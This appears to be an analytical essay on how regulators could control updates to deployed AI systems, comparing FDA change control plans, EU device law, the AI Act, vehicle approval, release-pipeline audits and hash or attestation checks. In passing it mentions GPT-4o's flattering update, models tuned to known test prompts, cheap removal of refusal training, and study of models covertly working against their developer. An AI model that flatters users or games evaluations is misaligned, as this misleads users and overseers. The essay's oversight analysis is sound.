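Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of those plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Among the plans with a notification method, 70% relied on labels or instructions for use, so a hospital might have to reread the manual to learn that its software had changed. Only 18% relied on release notes.

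Other studies report different counts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* finds 22 in radiology in 2025. Those two figures add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the studies cannot all be counting the same thing. Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary. In every count, most AI devices have no plan.

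Most of the changes covered by the plans in the radiology review involve retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and optimising the algorithm. None of the public summaries describes continuous performance monitoring or how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the system. The full plans may well contain both, since the FDA recommends that makers identify what triggers retraining. But a hospital that relies on the public summary cannot tell when to expect a new version.

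### European law on changed devices and AI systems

Under EU device law, devices with certificates under the EU's older directives may stay on sale for a transitional period, provided that the maker makes no *significant change* to their design or intended purpose. Official guidance (MDCG 2020-3) treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, and an ordinary bug fix or security update as minor. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this guidance applies only to those older certificates.

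For newer certificates, the notified body supervises changes mainly through the maker's quality management system. Makers of the riskiest devices also need the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether to supplement the existing certificate, much like extending a car's approval, or to require a new assessment.

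Under the AI Act, a change is a *substantial modification* if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Such a change requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer. A hospital or reseller that makes such a change takes on the developer's legal duties.

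The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in service if the developer determines the changes in advance and describes them in the technical documentation. A chatbot that engineers retrain every month does not learn in service in this sense, but planned monthly retraining appears to be exempt anyway because the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes.

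*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A developer might write "we will retrain the model monthly on new data" and argue that this covers every later version. The FDA would expect the plan to specify the changes, the test data and the pass marks. The EU's rules are also looser about who checks the plan. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the developer will write the plan, accept it under internal control and later decide whether an update fits it. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and it would be most useful for them to set out the minimum a plan should contain.

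General-purpose models have a separate threshold, based on the amount of computation used to modify them. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the threshold is $3 \times 10^{24}$. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

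Other developers whose modifications cross the threshold take on duties such as documenting the change, but they don't need approval. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later retraining counts as further work on the same model. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address many changes to the surrounding system. It is also a poor guide to risk, because removing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the threshold, and rewriting its system prompt takes none.

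### Triggers based on behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each tied to its own duty. They designed the triggers for general-purpose models accessed through a hosted service.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
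| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing allowance or tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces for the model) | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger is the easiest to enforce, because the developer only has to compare two manifests. It would have made OpenAI disclose the change to GPT-4o's system prompt on that Sunday in April 2025. The drift trigger might have caught the retrained weights two days earlier, because it registers any change in the answers, including changes that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But drift alone would only have required OpenAI to update its documents. The capability trigger, which would have required a new evaluation, might not have gone off, because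 OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good.

The scheme's component trigger covers only the parts around the model, so it misses changes to the weights and numerical precision. A developer could therefore retrain a model without disclosing it, as long as the tests showed no shift. Adding weights and numerical precision to the list would take very little effort.

The scheme also doesn't set how large a shift must be to require a new approval. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist numerical thresholds because these would raise their costs and give auditors more to question. Developers might also tune their models to the known test prompts while behaviour changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, but concede that neither would fully solve the problem.

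### Freezing one version or approving a range

An approval authority can freeze the approved version, so that every nontrivial change needs a new decision. It can also approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

The first argument for freezing a system is that all the evidence for approving it comes from one version. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that, in hospital software, evidence for one version of a model cannot automatically support a modified one. This is especially true of large AI models, because retraining them for one purpose can alter behaviour the developer did not intend to change. Freezing also makes inspection simple, because the inspector can compare hashes instead of trusting the developer's judgement about which updates matter. Finally, if the original tests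 missed a flaw, users of a frozen system have time to discover it and learn to work around it, whereas each retraining may introduce new flaws.

A system that is never updated can still perform worse over time as the conditions around it change. Hospitals buy new scanners, their patients change, and attackers find new ways past a filter. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI in service, reports that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline because such a decline is not a reportable event. An inspector could therefore confirm that a device exactly matches its approved version even though it no longer works well.

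Approving a range of updates lets the developer respond. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that without predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), regulatory bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients. I think timing is a stronger argument than speed.

The developer and the authority agree on the pass marks before an update is ready for release, so they are less tempted to explain away a bad result. Under a freeze, by contrast, a developer has an incentive to call each change trivial, and may put off a safety improvement to avoid a new review.

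The weakness of a range is that the authority approves versions it has never seen, and the pass marks cover only what the tests measure. If an authority had approved a range of updates to GPT-4o using OpenAI's own launch tests, which did not cover sycophancy, the April update would have fallen within that range. Ranges also remain modest in practice. In late 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any AI device that adapts in use, Healthcare Dive reports.

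The choice therefore depends on how completely the authority can list what might go wrong. For software that looks for one lung disease, sensitivity and specificity across patient groups capture most of what matters, so a range is reasonable. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose chatbot, so freezing is the safer starting point. Freezing also costs less for a hosted model than for a car. The developer can keep serving the approved snapshot to customers who need it while the authority examines the next one, although the developer must pay to run both.

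An authority can also mix the two approaches within one system. It could freeze the triage assistant's prompt, tools and filters, and approve a range for retraining on data from new patients of the same kind. Security patches could go ahead as long as they are recorded, and urgent safety fixes would need a separate, faster route.

### Five updates to the triage assistant

The table applies each test to five updates. It assumes that the assistant is a medical device in the EU's highest risk class, since a wrong answer could cost a life, and that the AI Act's rules already apply. The vehicle test and the three triggers apply only by analogy. The updates are:

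- a patch that closes a security hole in the serving software;
- the new prompt with "severe chest pain";
- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights;
- weights retrained on recent patients;
- a tool that lets the assistant order blood tests.

| Update | Vehicle test | FDA | EU device law | AI Act | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Record only | Record only | No approval | Not substantial | None, unless answers shift |
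| New prompt | New tests and extension | New submission | Approval by notified body | Probably substantial | Disclose; re-evaluate after a large shift |
| Lower precision | Revision if old tests still hold, otherwise extension | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Approval if it could affect performance | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance | None, unless answers shift |
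| Retrained weights | New tests and extension | New submission, unless a PCCP covers it | Approval by notified body | Exempt if planned, otherwise probably substantial | None, unless answers shift |
| New tool | Extension or new approval | New submission | Approval, perhaps a new assessment | Substantial, because the purpose changes | Disclose; re-evaluate if it adds a dangerous capability |

The tests give the most consistent results for the patch and the tool. Even the patch should get a quick check, because new serving software can change some answers. The prompt edit is the smallest of the five updates, at one word, but it would probably need review under every legal test because it changes which patients see a doctor first.

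Lowering a model's numerical precision is the hardest update to classify. Nobody can tell from the files whether switching to 8-bit weights will make the model's advice worse, so the developer has to run the tests before it knows whether the update needs a new approval. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could settle this in advance by setting the test score the updated model must reach to avoid a new approval. The FDA already accepts such plans for some technical changes, such as different compatible hardware or updated cloud infrastructure.

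A plan makes the most difference for retraining. With a suitable PCCP, the developer can release the new weights after testing them, rather than filing a submission and waiting. Under the AI Act, a much vaguer plan could be enough to exempt the same retraining.

### Twenty small losses

All of these tests can fail if the developer compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose that the triage assistant sorted 90% of test cases correctly when the authority approved it, and that the developer may release any update that loses no more than one percentage point against its predecessor. Twenty updates follow, each half a point worse than the last. After $n$ updates the score is

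$$s_n = 90 - 0.5n,$$

so $s_{20} = 80$. Every update passed, yet the assistant now gets one case in five wrong instead of one in ten. With monthly updates this takes twenty months, and with daily updates less than three weeks.

Other rules would have stopped the decline:

| Rule for each update | First update to fail |
|---|---|
| Lose no more than 1 point against the previous version | None |
| Score at least 85 | 11th |
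| Lose no more than 1 point against the approved version | 3rd |

A fixed minimum score of 85, like the legal limits in vehicle tests, prevents the worst outcome but allows the developer to let the score fall from its approved level to 85. Only comparing the updated system with the approved version keeps it close to what the authority accepted.

The FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the most recent version. Testing against the most recent version can catch a sudden drop that a test against the original would miss. If earlier updates had raised the device's score to 95, a fall to 90 would pass a test against the approved version, although patients would be worse off than with the previous one. Fibresolve's update had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy, but the developer compared its subgroup results with those of the previous version. Over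 twenty updates tested this way, results for a small group of patients could decline a little each time while overall accuracy stayed above its targets.

The AI Act is less explicit. It defines a substantial modification as "a change", so a developer might consider each of the twenty updates separately and conclude that none counts. But the definition refers back to the initial assessment, so an authority has good grounds to treat the twenty updates as one change from the version that the developer assessed.

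Comparison with the approved version also helps with random error. If the assistant gets about 90% of 1,000 test cases right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or nearly one percentage point. A loss of half a point disappears in that noise. If each version faced its own separate set of cases, the developer would need roughly 28,000 cases per version before half a point exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number, but the test would still have to be large. A loss of ten points is obvious with 1,000.

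The baseline for comparison can change after the first approval. When a maker seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a predetermined change control plan, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as the comparison for the next device. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes the maker has already made under the plan, though it expects a summary of them. An authority that accepts a new baseline should therefore record the total change since the first approval. Otherwise, a series of new baselines will hide the same decline that a series of small updates would.

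The test cases also become less reliable with reuse. If the developer keeps choosing updates by their score on the same cases, it gradually fits the assistant to those cases, and the score can stay at 90 while real patients get worse advice. The authority needs new cases from time to time, and it has to run the approved version on them too, because if the new cases are harder, an update that scores 87 may be no worse than the approved version. The authority can do this only if the developer has kept the approved weights, prompt and filters in working order.

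## Auditing how the developer releases updates

Every comparison with the approved version relies on the developer, which writes the manifest, runs the tests and decides which updates to report. An authority that sees only the results cannot tell whether somebody skipped a test or filled in the record a month later. Vehicle and device regulators have the same problem with factories, so they audit the maker's procedures as well as its products.

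### Conformity of production, step by step

A carmaker may build a million cars under one type approval. Annex IV of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out how the approval authority checks that the cars match the approved type.

The process starts before the approval, with an *initial assessment* of whether the maker's arrangements will ensure that every car matches the approved type. The authority can do this itself, send a designated body, or rely on an authority in another member state, which then supplies a statement listing the plants it covered and the documents it examined. It can also accept the maker's certificate under ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. However, if a member state has recently withdrawn one of the maker's approvals because of poor production control, the authority must also verify that the maker has made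 the necessary improvements.

The authority and the maker also agree on a *control plan* for each approval, which lists the checks the maker will carry out and how often. The maker tests its products at the agreed intervals, analyses the results to see whether quality is stable, and keeps the records for an agreed period of up to ten years. If a sample fails, the maker must test further samples and do whatever is necessary to make production conform again.

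After approval, the authority audits the maker at intervals that depend on the risk, but at least once every three years. The maker must open its manufacturing, testing, storage and distribution sites to the inspector and show its production and test records. The inspector may pick samples at random for physical tests in the maker's laboratory or at a technical service. Inspectors who find the controls unsatisfactory, or who want to verify the maker's earlier results, must send samples to the technical service rather than the maker's laboratory.

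A carmaker can lose its approval because of poor procedures, even if its cars meet the technical requirements. The current version of the international agreement behind the UN's vehicle regulations (United Nations, 2016) requires a country to withdraw an approval, at least temporarily, if the maker has not corrected a breach of the production conditions within six months.

This scheme assumes that the design stays fixed while individual cars vary, because a worn tool or a bad batch of steel can spoil some of them. With a hosted AI model, most of the variation is in the design, because the developer may change it every week but can copy the weights perfectly onto a thousand servers. An auditor should therefore mainly sample successive releases. It is still worth comparing a few servers, since their settings sometimes differ.

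### The certificate for managing updates

UN Regulation No. 156 adds an audit of how carmakers manage software updates. A carmaker needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, its procedures for identifying software, judging whether an update affects an approval, confirming that the update suits the cars that will receive it, and protecting the update from tampering. The certificate lasts at most three years, after which the authority has to reassess the system. The authority can also check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

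The regulation requires the authority to examine the maker's decisions periodically, particularly decisions not to notify it of an update, and allows it to do so by sampling. The unreported updates are a good place for auditors to start, because nobody outside the company has looked at them. For an AI service that changes every week, they would probably be the great majority of updates.

The certificate names the version of the regulation that it covers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's forum added this detail with the 01 series of amendments because the new rules may require makers to change their management systems. In September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of one another's certificates, although their countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. Carmakers replied that they might need such recognition in some situations. An AI developer with users in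 fifty countries would need it more, since fifty authorities could each ask to audit the same release process.

### Quality audits of device makers

Medical device makers generally follow ISO 13485, an international quality management standard for their industry. It requires them to review, verify and approve a design change before making it, and to validate it where appropriate. They must also control their suppliers, investigate complaints and audit themselves.

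The FDA's revised quality system rule has incorporated ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. It also gives FDA inspectors access to the maker's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule largely shielded from them. An AI developer's internal audits would be equally valuable to an outsider, because they record problems that the staff already know about. But employees may write less frankly if they expect an inspector to read the audits.

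The FDA inspects medical device makers itself, on a schedule that depends on risk. In the EU, a notified body audits them at least once every twelve months. At least once every five years, it must also arrive unannounced and test a sample of devices against the technical documentation. The minimum audit frequency for European device makers is therefore about three times that for carmakers. Even so, an AI developer that releases weekly would make 52 changes between annual audits.

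### What announced visits missed at PIP

The EU introduced unannounced audits after a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved documents. By most estimates, between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide received its implants. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or asked for tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told employees to hide the truth from the auditors.

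In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French medicines agency inspectors found the unapproved silicone at the factory. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

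A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, because PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. For devices in the highest risk class, EU law now requires the notified body to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials the maker bought or produced match the number of finished devices.

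An AI developer could commit fraud by keeping perfect records of the approved model while serving a cheaper one. For example, storing weights at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need. Auditors could check for this by comparing the developer's recorded computing use with the use expected from its traffic and the approved precision. A mismatch would prove little by itself, since better serving software also reduces computing use, but it would justify inspecting the servers. Unannounced access is easier to arrange than in a factory, because the auditor can have a permanent read-only account and log in without telling anyone.

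### Approving the company instead of the product

If an auditor can establish that a company tests its software properly, an authority might approve the company and stop reviewing each product. The FDA explored this idea in its Software Precertification pilot. In September 2017 it chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It planned to judge companies on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". Precertified companies could have released some lower-risk software without review and received a shorter review for the rest, while the FDA monitored how the software performed in use.

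The FDA ended its Software Precertification pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation. US law required the agency to evaluate devices, so it could not replace a review of a product with a favorable assessment of the company. The FDA could test the idea only alongside an existing route for new types of device, and companies submitted few suitable products. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the narrower power to approve predetermined change control plans, each of which covers only listed changes to one product.

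No company used precertification to sell unreviewed software, so the pilot did not show whether such software would have been safe. The FDA would also have had to keep its judgements of companies up to date. Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy seven months after the pilot ended, and a company in financial trouble may soon lose the engineers who impressed the assessors. Regulation No. 156 is more cautious because it requires both a certificate for the maker and approval of the product. That combination suits AI better, since an authority cannot review every release but can review the first one and audit how the developer produces the rest.

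### What to ask for in a release pipeline

Software companies use a *release pipeline*, the series of automated and manual steps that takes a change from an engineer's computer to users. Just as the authority inspects a car factory's production line and test bench, it should ask an AI developer for the records its pipeline produces.

| What to ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The log of all changes to the live service, exported directly from the deployment software | Changes that are missing from the developer's register |
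| The decision on whether each update needed approval | A reason that somebody with the authority to decide wrote before the release |
| The test report, with the hash of the tested configuration | The same hash in the deployment log |
| Failed tests and objections from staff | Who overruled them, and why |
| The accounts that can edit prompts, filters or routing directly | Edits that bypassed the tests |
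| Emergency changes and trials on a small share of users | A full review soon afterwards |

Suppose the auditor's sample includes the triage assistant's "severe chest pain" update. The test report and the deployment log both show 08be61c7 as the code for the whole configuration, and a manager signed the release the day before it went live. The recorded decision is "minor wording change, no approval needed". That decision is dangerously wrong, even though the file is complete. The auditor needs a nurse or doctor on the team to notice this, or must at least pass the wording to one.

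Auditors can also test the release pipeline directly by asking an engineer to release a harmless change, such as an extra space in the prompt, to a copy of the service without running the tests. If the change goes through, engineers can skip the tests even if the developer's manual requires them. This check takes a few minutes and is hard to fake if the auditor chooses the change.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in OpenAI's usual tests, so this kind of audit would have found little wrong with it. The best clue would have been the expert testers' doubts, which is why the auditor should ask for objections as well as scores. An auditor who only checked that OpenAI had followed its procedure would not have noticed that the procedure had no test for sycophancy. The auditor should also ask how the developer chooses its tests and whether it adds one after each incident.

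Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Release audits have an advantage over model evaluations here, because an auditor who compares a test report with a deployment log can use the same method on next year's model.

### How many release records to check

A developer that releases once a week makes about $3 \times 52 = 156$ releases between three-yearly audits. Suppose that eight of them skipped their checks. If the inspector draws $n$ records at random, the probability that none of the eight is among them is

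$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{\binom{148}{n}}{\binom{156}{n}}.$$

The numerator counts the ways of choosing $n$ records from the 148 good ones, and the denominator counts the ways of choosing $n$ from all 156. An inspector who reads ten records has a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong. That chance falls to 5.2% with 47 records and 4.9% with 48, so the inspector needs to read 48 records, nearly a third of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped check.

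The table repeats the calculation for other release rates, assuming the developer skips its checks on about one release in twenty. The last column shows how many records the inspector would need if the developer had skipped them on only one release.

| Rate | Releases in three years | Skipped | Records for a 95% chance | Records if only one skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 36 | 2 | 28 | 35 |
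| Weekly | 156 | 8 | 48 | 149 |
| Daily | 1,095 | 56 | 56 | 1,041 |

An inspector needs to check barely more records for daily releases than for weekly ones, because the sample size depends mainly on the share of bad releases and much less on the total number. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated lapses, but the inspector would have to read almost every record to find a single lapse reliably.

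The 95% figure depends on three assumptions. The inspector must choose the records, because a developer asked for "48 examples" will send its best ones. The list of releases must be complete, because a release the developer left off cannot be sampled. The inspector must also be able to recognise a bad record when reading it. If half of the bad records look fine because somebody filled them in afterwards, the chance of detecting one in a sample of 48 falls to about 77%.

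A short program can remove much of the need for sampling by checking all 1,095 daily releases and flagging any that lack a test report or whose tested hash differs from the deployed one. The inspector can then spend their time reading the decisions, which takes judgement. When choosing which decisions to read, it makes sense to draw more heavily from prompt edits, emergency changes and updates that the developer classed as minor. Testing doesn't destroy a model, so the inspector can also rerun the tests on a few old releases, provided the developer has kept them.

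An audit every three years can show whether a developer is disciplined, but even with a perfect sample of releases, it may find problems too late to protect users. If the developer skips a check the week after an audit, nearly three years may pass before anyone outside finds out. By then, users will have spent a week with the faulty version and moved on to later ones. Protecting them requires more frequent checks, which an automatic feed of release records could provide. If an inspector finds one skipped check, they should examine all the other releases and ask whether the developer built later versions on the faulty one.

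### The AI Act's quality management duties

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The developer must write down its procedures for managing modifications and for testing the system before, during and after development, including how often it will test. It must also document how it handles data, risk, incidents and record-keeping, and which managers are accountable. It must keep this documentation for ten years after the AI system goes on the market. An auditor can then check whether the developer followed its own procedures, for example whether it tested every prompt edit if it had committed to do so.

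The Act is weaker on who does the checking. Where a notified body is involved, it must audit the developer periodically and may visit its premises and run further tests. But the Act sets no minimum interval between audits and does not require unannounced visits, although the EU had learned from the PIP scandal why they matter. For most Annex III uses, the developer assesses its own quality system under internal control. National authorities can demand the documents later, but they don't have to make regular visits. AI in medical devices will be checked more closely because notified bodies already audit device makers every year. The quality management duties don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless it is part of a high-risk system.

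Some pressure on developers may come from their customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. It covers testing, auditability, internal audit and the risks of relying on outside suppliers. A bank that expects questions on these points has a reason to require access to release records in its contract with the developer.

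### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The largest American developers have agreed to outside audits without any law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to verify that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else.

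The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which includes xAI, is now on the list of companies. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

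The accord also does not specify who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define the auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A notified body needs a public designation before it can certify, and even that requirement did not prevent the failure at PIP.

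The accord's scope is the larger problem for anyone checking deployed versions. Mascellino describes the controls as covering dangerous capabilities, alignment and models that break into other computer systems. An auditor could examine all of these without checking whether the deployed version is the one that was evaluated.

Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators come closest to a release audit. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture who will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They can talk to staff, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company has begun to give similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced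 AI models and will publish its results. These evaluators could compare the test reports with the deployment log, though neither announcement lists this as a task. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give assessors access to some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the assessment, these include source code, saved versions of models and monitoring systems. The first assessments concern training and internal use, so they will not cover updates to the public service. One assessor, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developer. Mowshowitz welcomes the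 choice of assessors but considers their access well short of what Sam Altman promised in September, which was the same access as employees.

The publication terms are also more restrictive than an approval authority would accept for itself. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These protections for trade secrets are reasonable in a public report, but an approval authority would need the unredacted version to decide whether the approval still stands.

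Another weakness is that developers pay their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to accept the files the client offers. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Device makers also pay their notified bodies, as PIP paid TÜV Rheinland. One remedy that needs no new source of funding is to let the approval authority choose which release records the auditor opens and receive the findings at the same time as the developer.

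## Checking the running system with the developer's cooperation

A release log shows which version the developer meant to deploy. Someone has to examine the running system to find out whether that version is answering users, and with a hosted model the developer has to let them. The methods range from hashing the files on a server, which takes minutes, to proving mathematically that the approved version produced a given answer, which currently takes 40 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer.

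### Signed files and hash checks

A developer can sign its manifest of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can then confirm that the holder of the key issued the manifest and that no file on it has changed since. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer. A customer downloads the model, the signature and the certificate, then runs a free program that hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

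An approval authority could add its own signature to the triage assistant's manifest. The developer's servers could then refuse to load files without that signature, which would stop an engineer from deploying an unapproved version by mistake. A dishonest developer could simply remove the check. And a valid signature says nothing about which files a server has actually loaded, so an inspector has to go and look:

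1. The inspector picks several servers at random from those handling live traffic.
2. An engineer takes each one out of service and restarts it from a clean copy of its operating system.
3. The inspector runs their own hashing program on the files that the server is about to load and compares the results with the approved manifest.
4. The inspector watches the server load those files, then compares the prompt, filter rules, routing rules and settings in use with the authority's copies.
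5. The server goes back into service, and the inspector confirms that users' requests are reaching it.

Hashing is quick even for large models, taking just over three minutes for 400 gigabytes of weights at two gigabytes per second. Restarting the server matters more than the speed of hashing, because a server that has been running for a month may hold different weights in memory from those on its disk. Even a careful visit covers only a few servers on one afternoon, and the developer can change the files after the inspector leaves.

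### How gambling regulators check gaming machines

Gambling regulators already check software this way. Many of them rely on standards from Gaming Laboratories International, a company that tests gambling equipment. Its standard for slot machines, GLI-11, requires the machine to check its own critical software and to stop if the check fails. The machine must also let an inspector check the software externally, for example by connecting a verification device to a port or by removing the memory and reading it elsewhere. The laboratory has to accept the checking method before the machine is approved. In the casino, an inspector compares the software's hash with the one on record for the approved version.

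Inspectors need the outside check because a rigged machine could display the correct hash no matter what software it was running. Some verification protocols let the inspector supply a random number that the machine must mix into the calculation, so it cannot replay a stored answer. A machine that kept a spare copy of the approved software could still hash that copy, so reading the memory directly is safer. Regulators also have to watch their own staff. Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines in the early 1990s to pay out after a particular sequence of coins.

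Online casinos are a closer precedent for AI because their games run on the operator's servers. GLI-19, the laboratory's standard for them, calls for a check of all critical software components at least once every 24 hours and whenever the regulator asks. The check covers configuration files and the parts of databases that affect the games. The standard also calls for a way to verify each component independently of the system's own security software.

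A daily automated check would suit a hosted AI model too, but an inspector would find it harder to rely on. A gambler plays on the same slot machine that the inspector opened, whereas an AI service may send each request to any of thousands of servers. The weights are in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), where an outside program cannot easily read them. The service also assembles part of the system's input, including retrieved documents, separately for each request. A developer that releases weekly would need a new approved hash every week, or a rule for which new hashes the authority should accept.

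### Attestation, step by step

With attestation, the computer reports what it has loaded, in a form that its owner should not be able to fake. This depends on secure hardware, a processor that encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter the contents. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also have this protection, so it can cover the chips that run the model.

Suppose the triage assistant runs on such a machine.

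**Measurement.** As the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This launch measurement covers the program that serves the model but usually not the weights, which the program loads later. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to include the weights while keeping them secret, in which an open-source server program hashes them and adds the hash to the evidence. An outsider can trust that hash after reading the program's source code, because the hardware confirms that this is the program running. The program could hash the prompt, filters and other components in the same way to produce the code for the whole approved configuration, f3927ad4.

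**The signed report.** The regulator sends a random number, and the processor returns a report that contains this number, the launch measurement and the configuration hash. The random number shows that the report is new. The processor signs the report with a key that the regulator can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU supplies its own signed report.

**The link to each answer.** So far the regulator knows what the machine loaded, but not whether a given answer came from it. To close this gap, the server program creates a signing key inside the protected memory and includes the public half in the report. If $R$ is the configuration hash, $x$ the request, $y$ the answer and $t$ a random number from the person asking, the program attaches to each answer the signature

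$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(R \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, t\big).$$

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar design. The system hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a record linking the model, input, system prompt and output. *KNOX* (2026), a design for a "regulatory sandbox", also hashes the weights once per run, but hashes each input and output separately, so the overhead per answer stays small.

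The regulator checks the manufacturer's signature, confirms that the launch measurement belongs to a server program it has reviewed, and compares $R$ with the approved code. If someone had changed "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" in the prompt, the report would show 08be61c7 instead of f3927ad4.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that publish fingerprints of their code and keep public logs of their certificates, so that an auditor, or anyone else, can check afterwards what ran on a given day. A regulator could use the same certificates to check which model was running, if the developer included the weights in the measurement. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which uses secure hardware to protect users' prompts.

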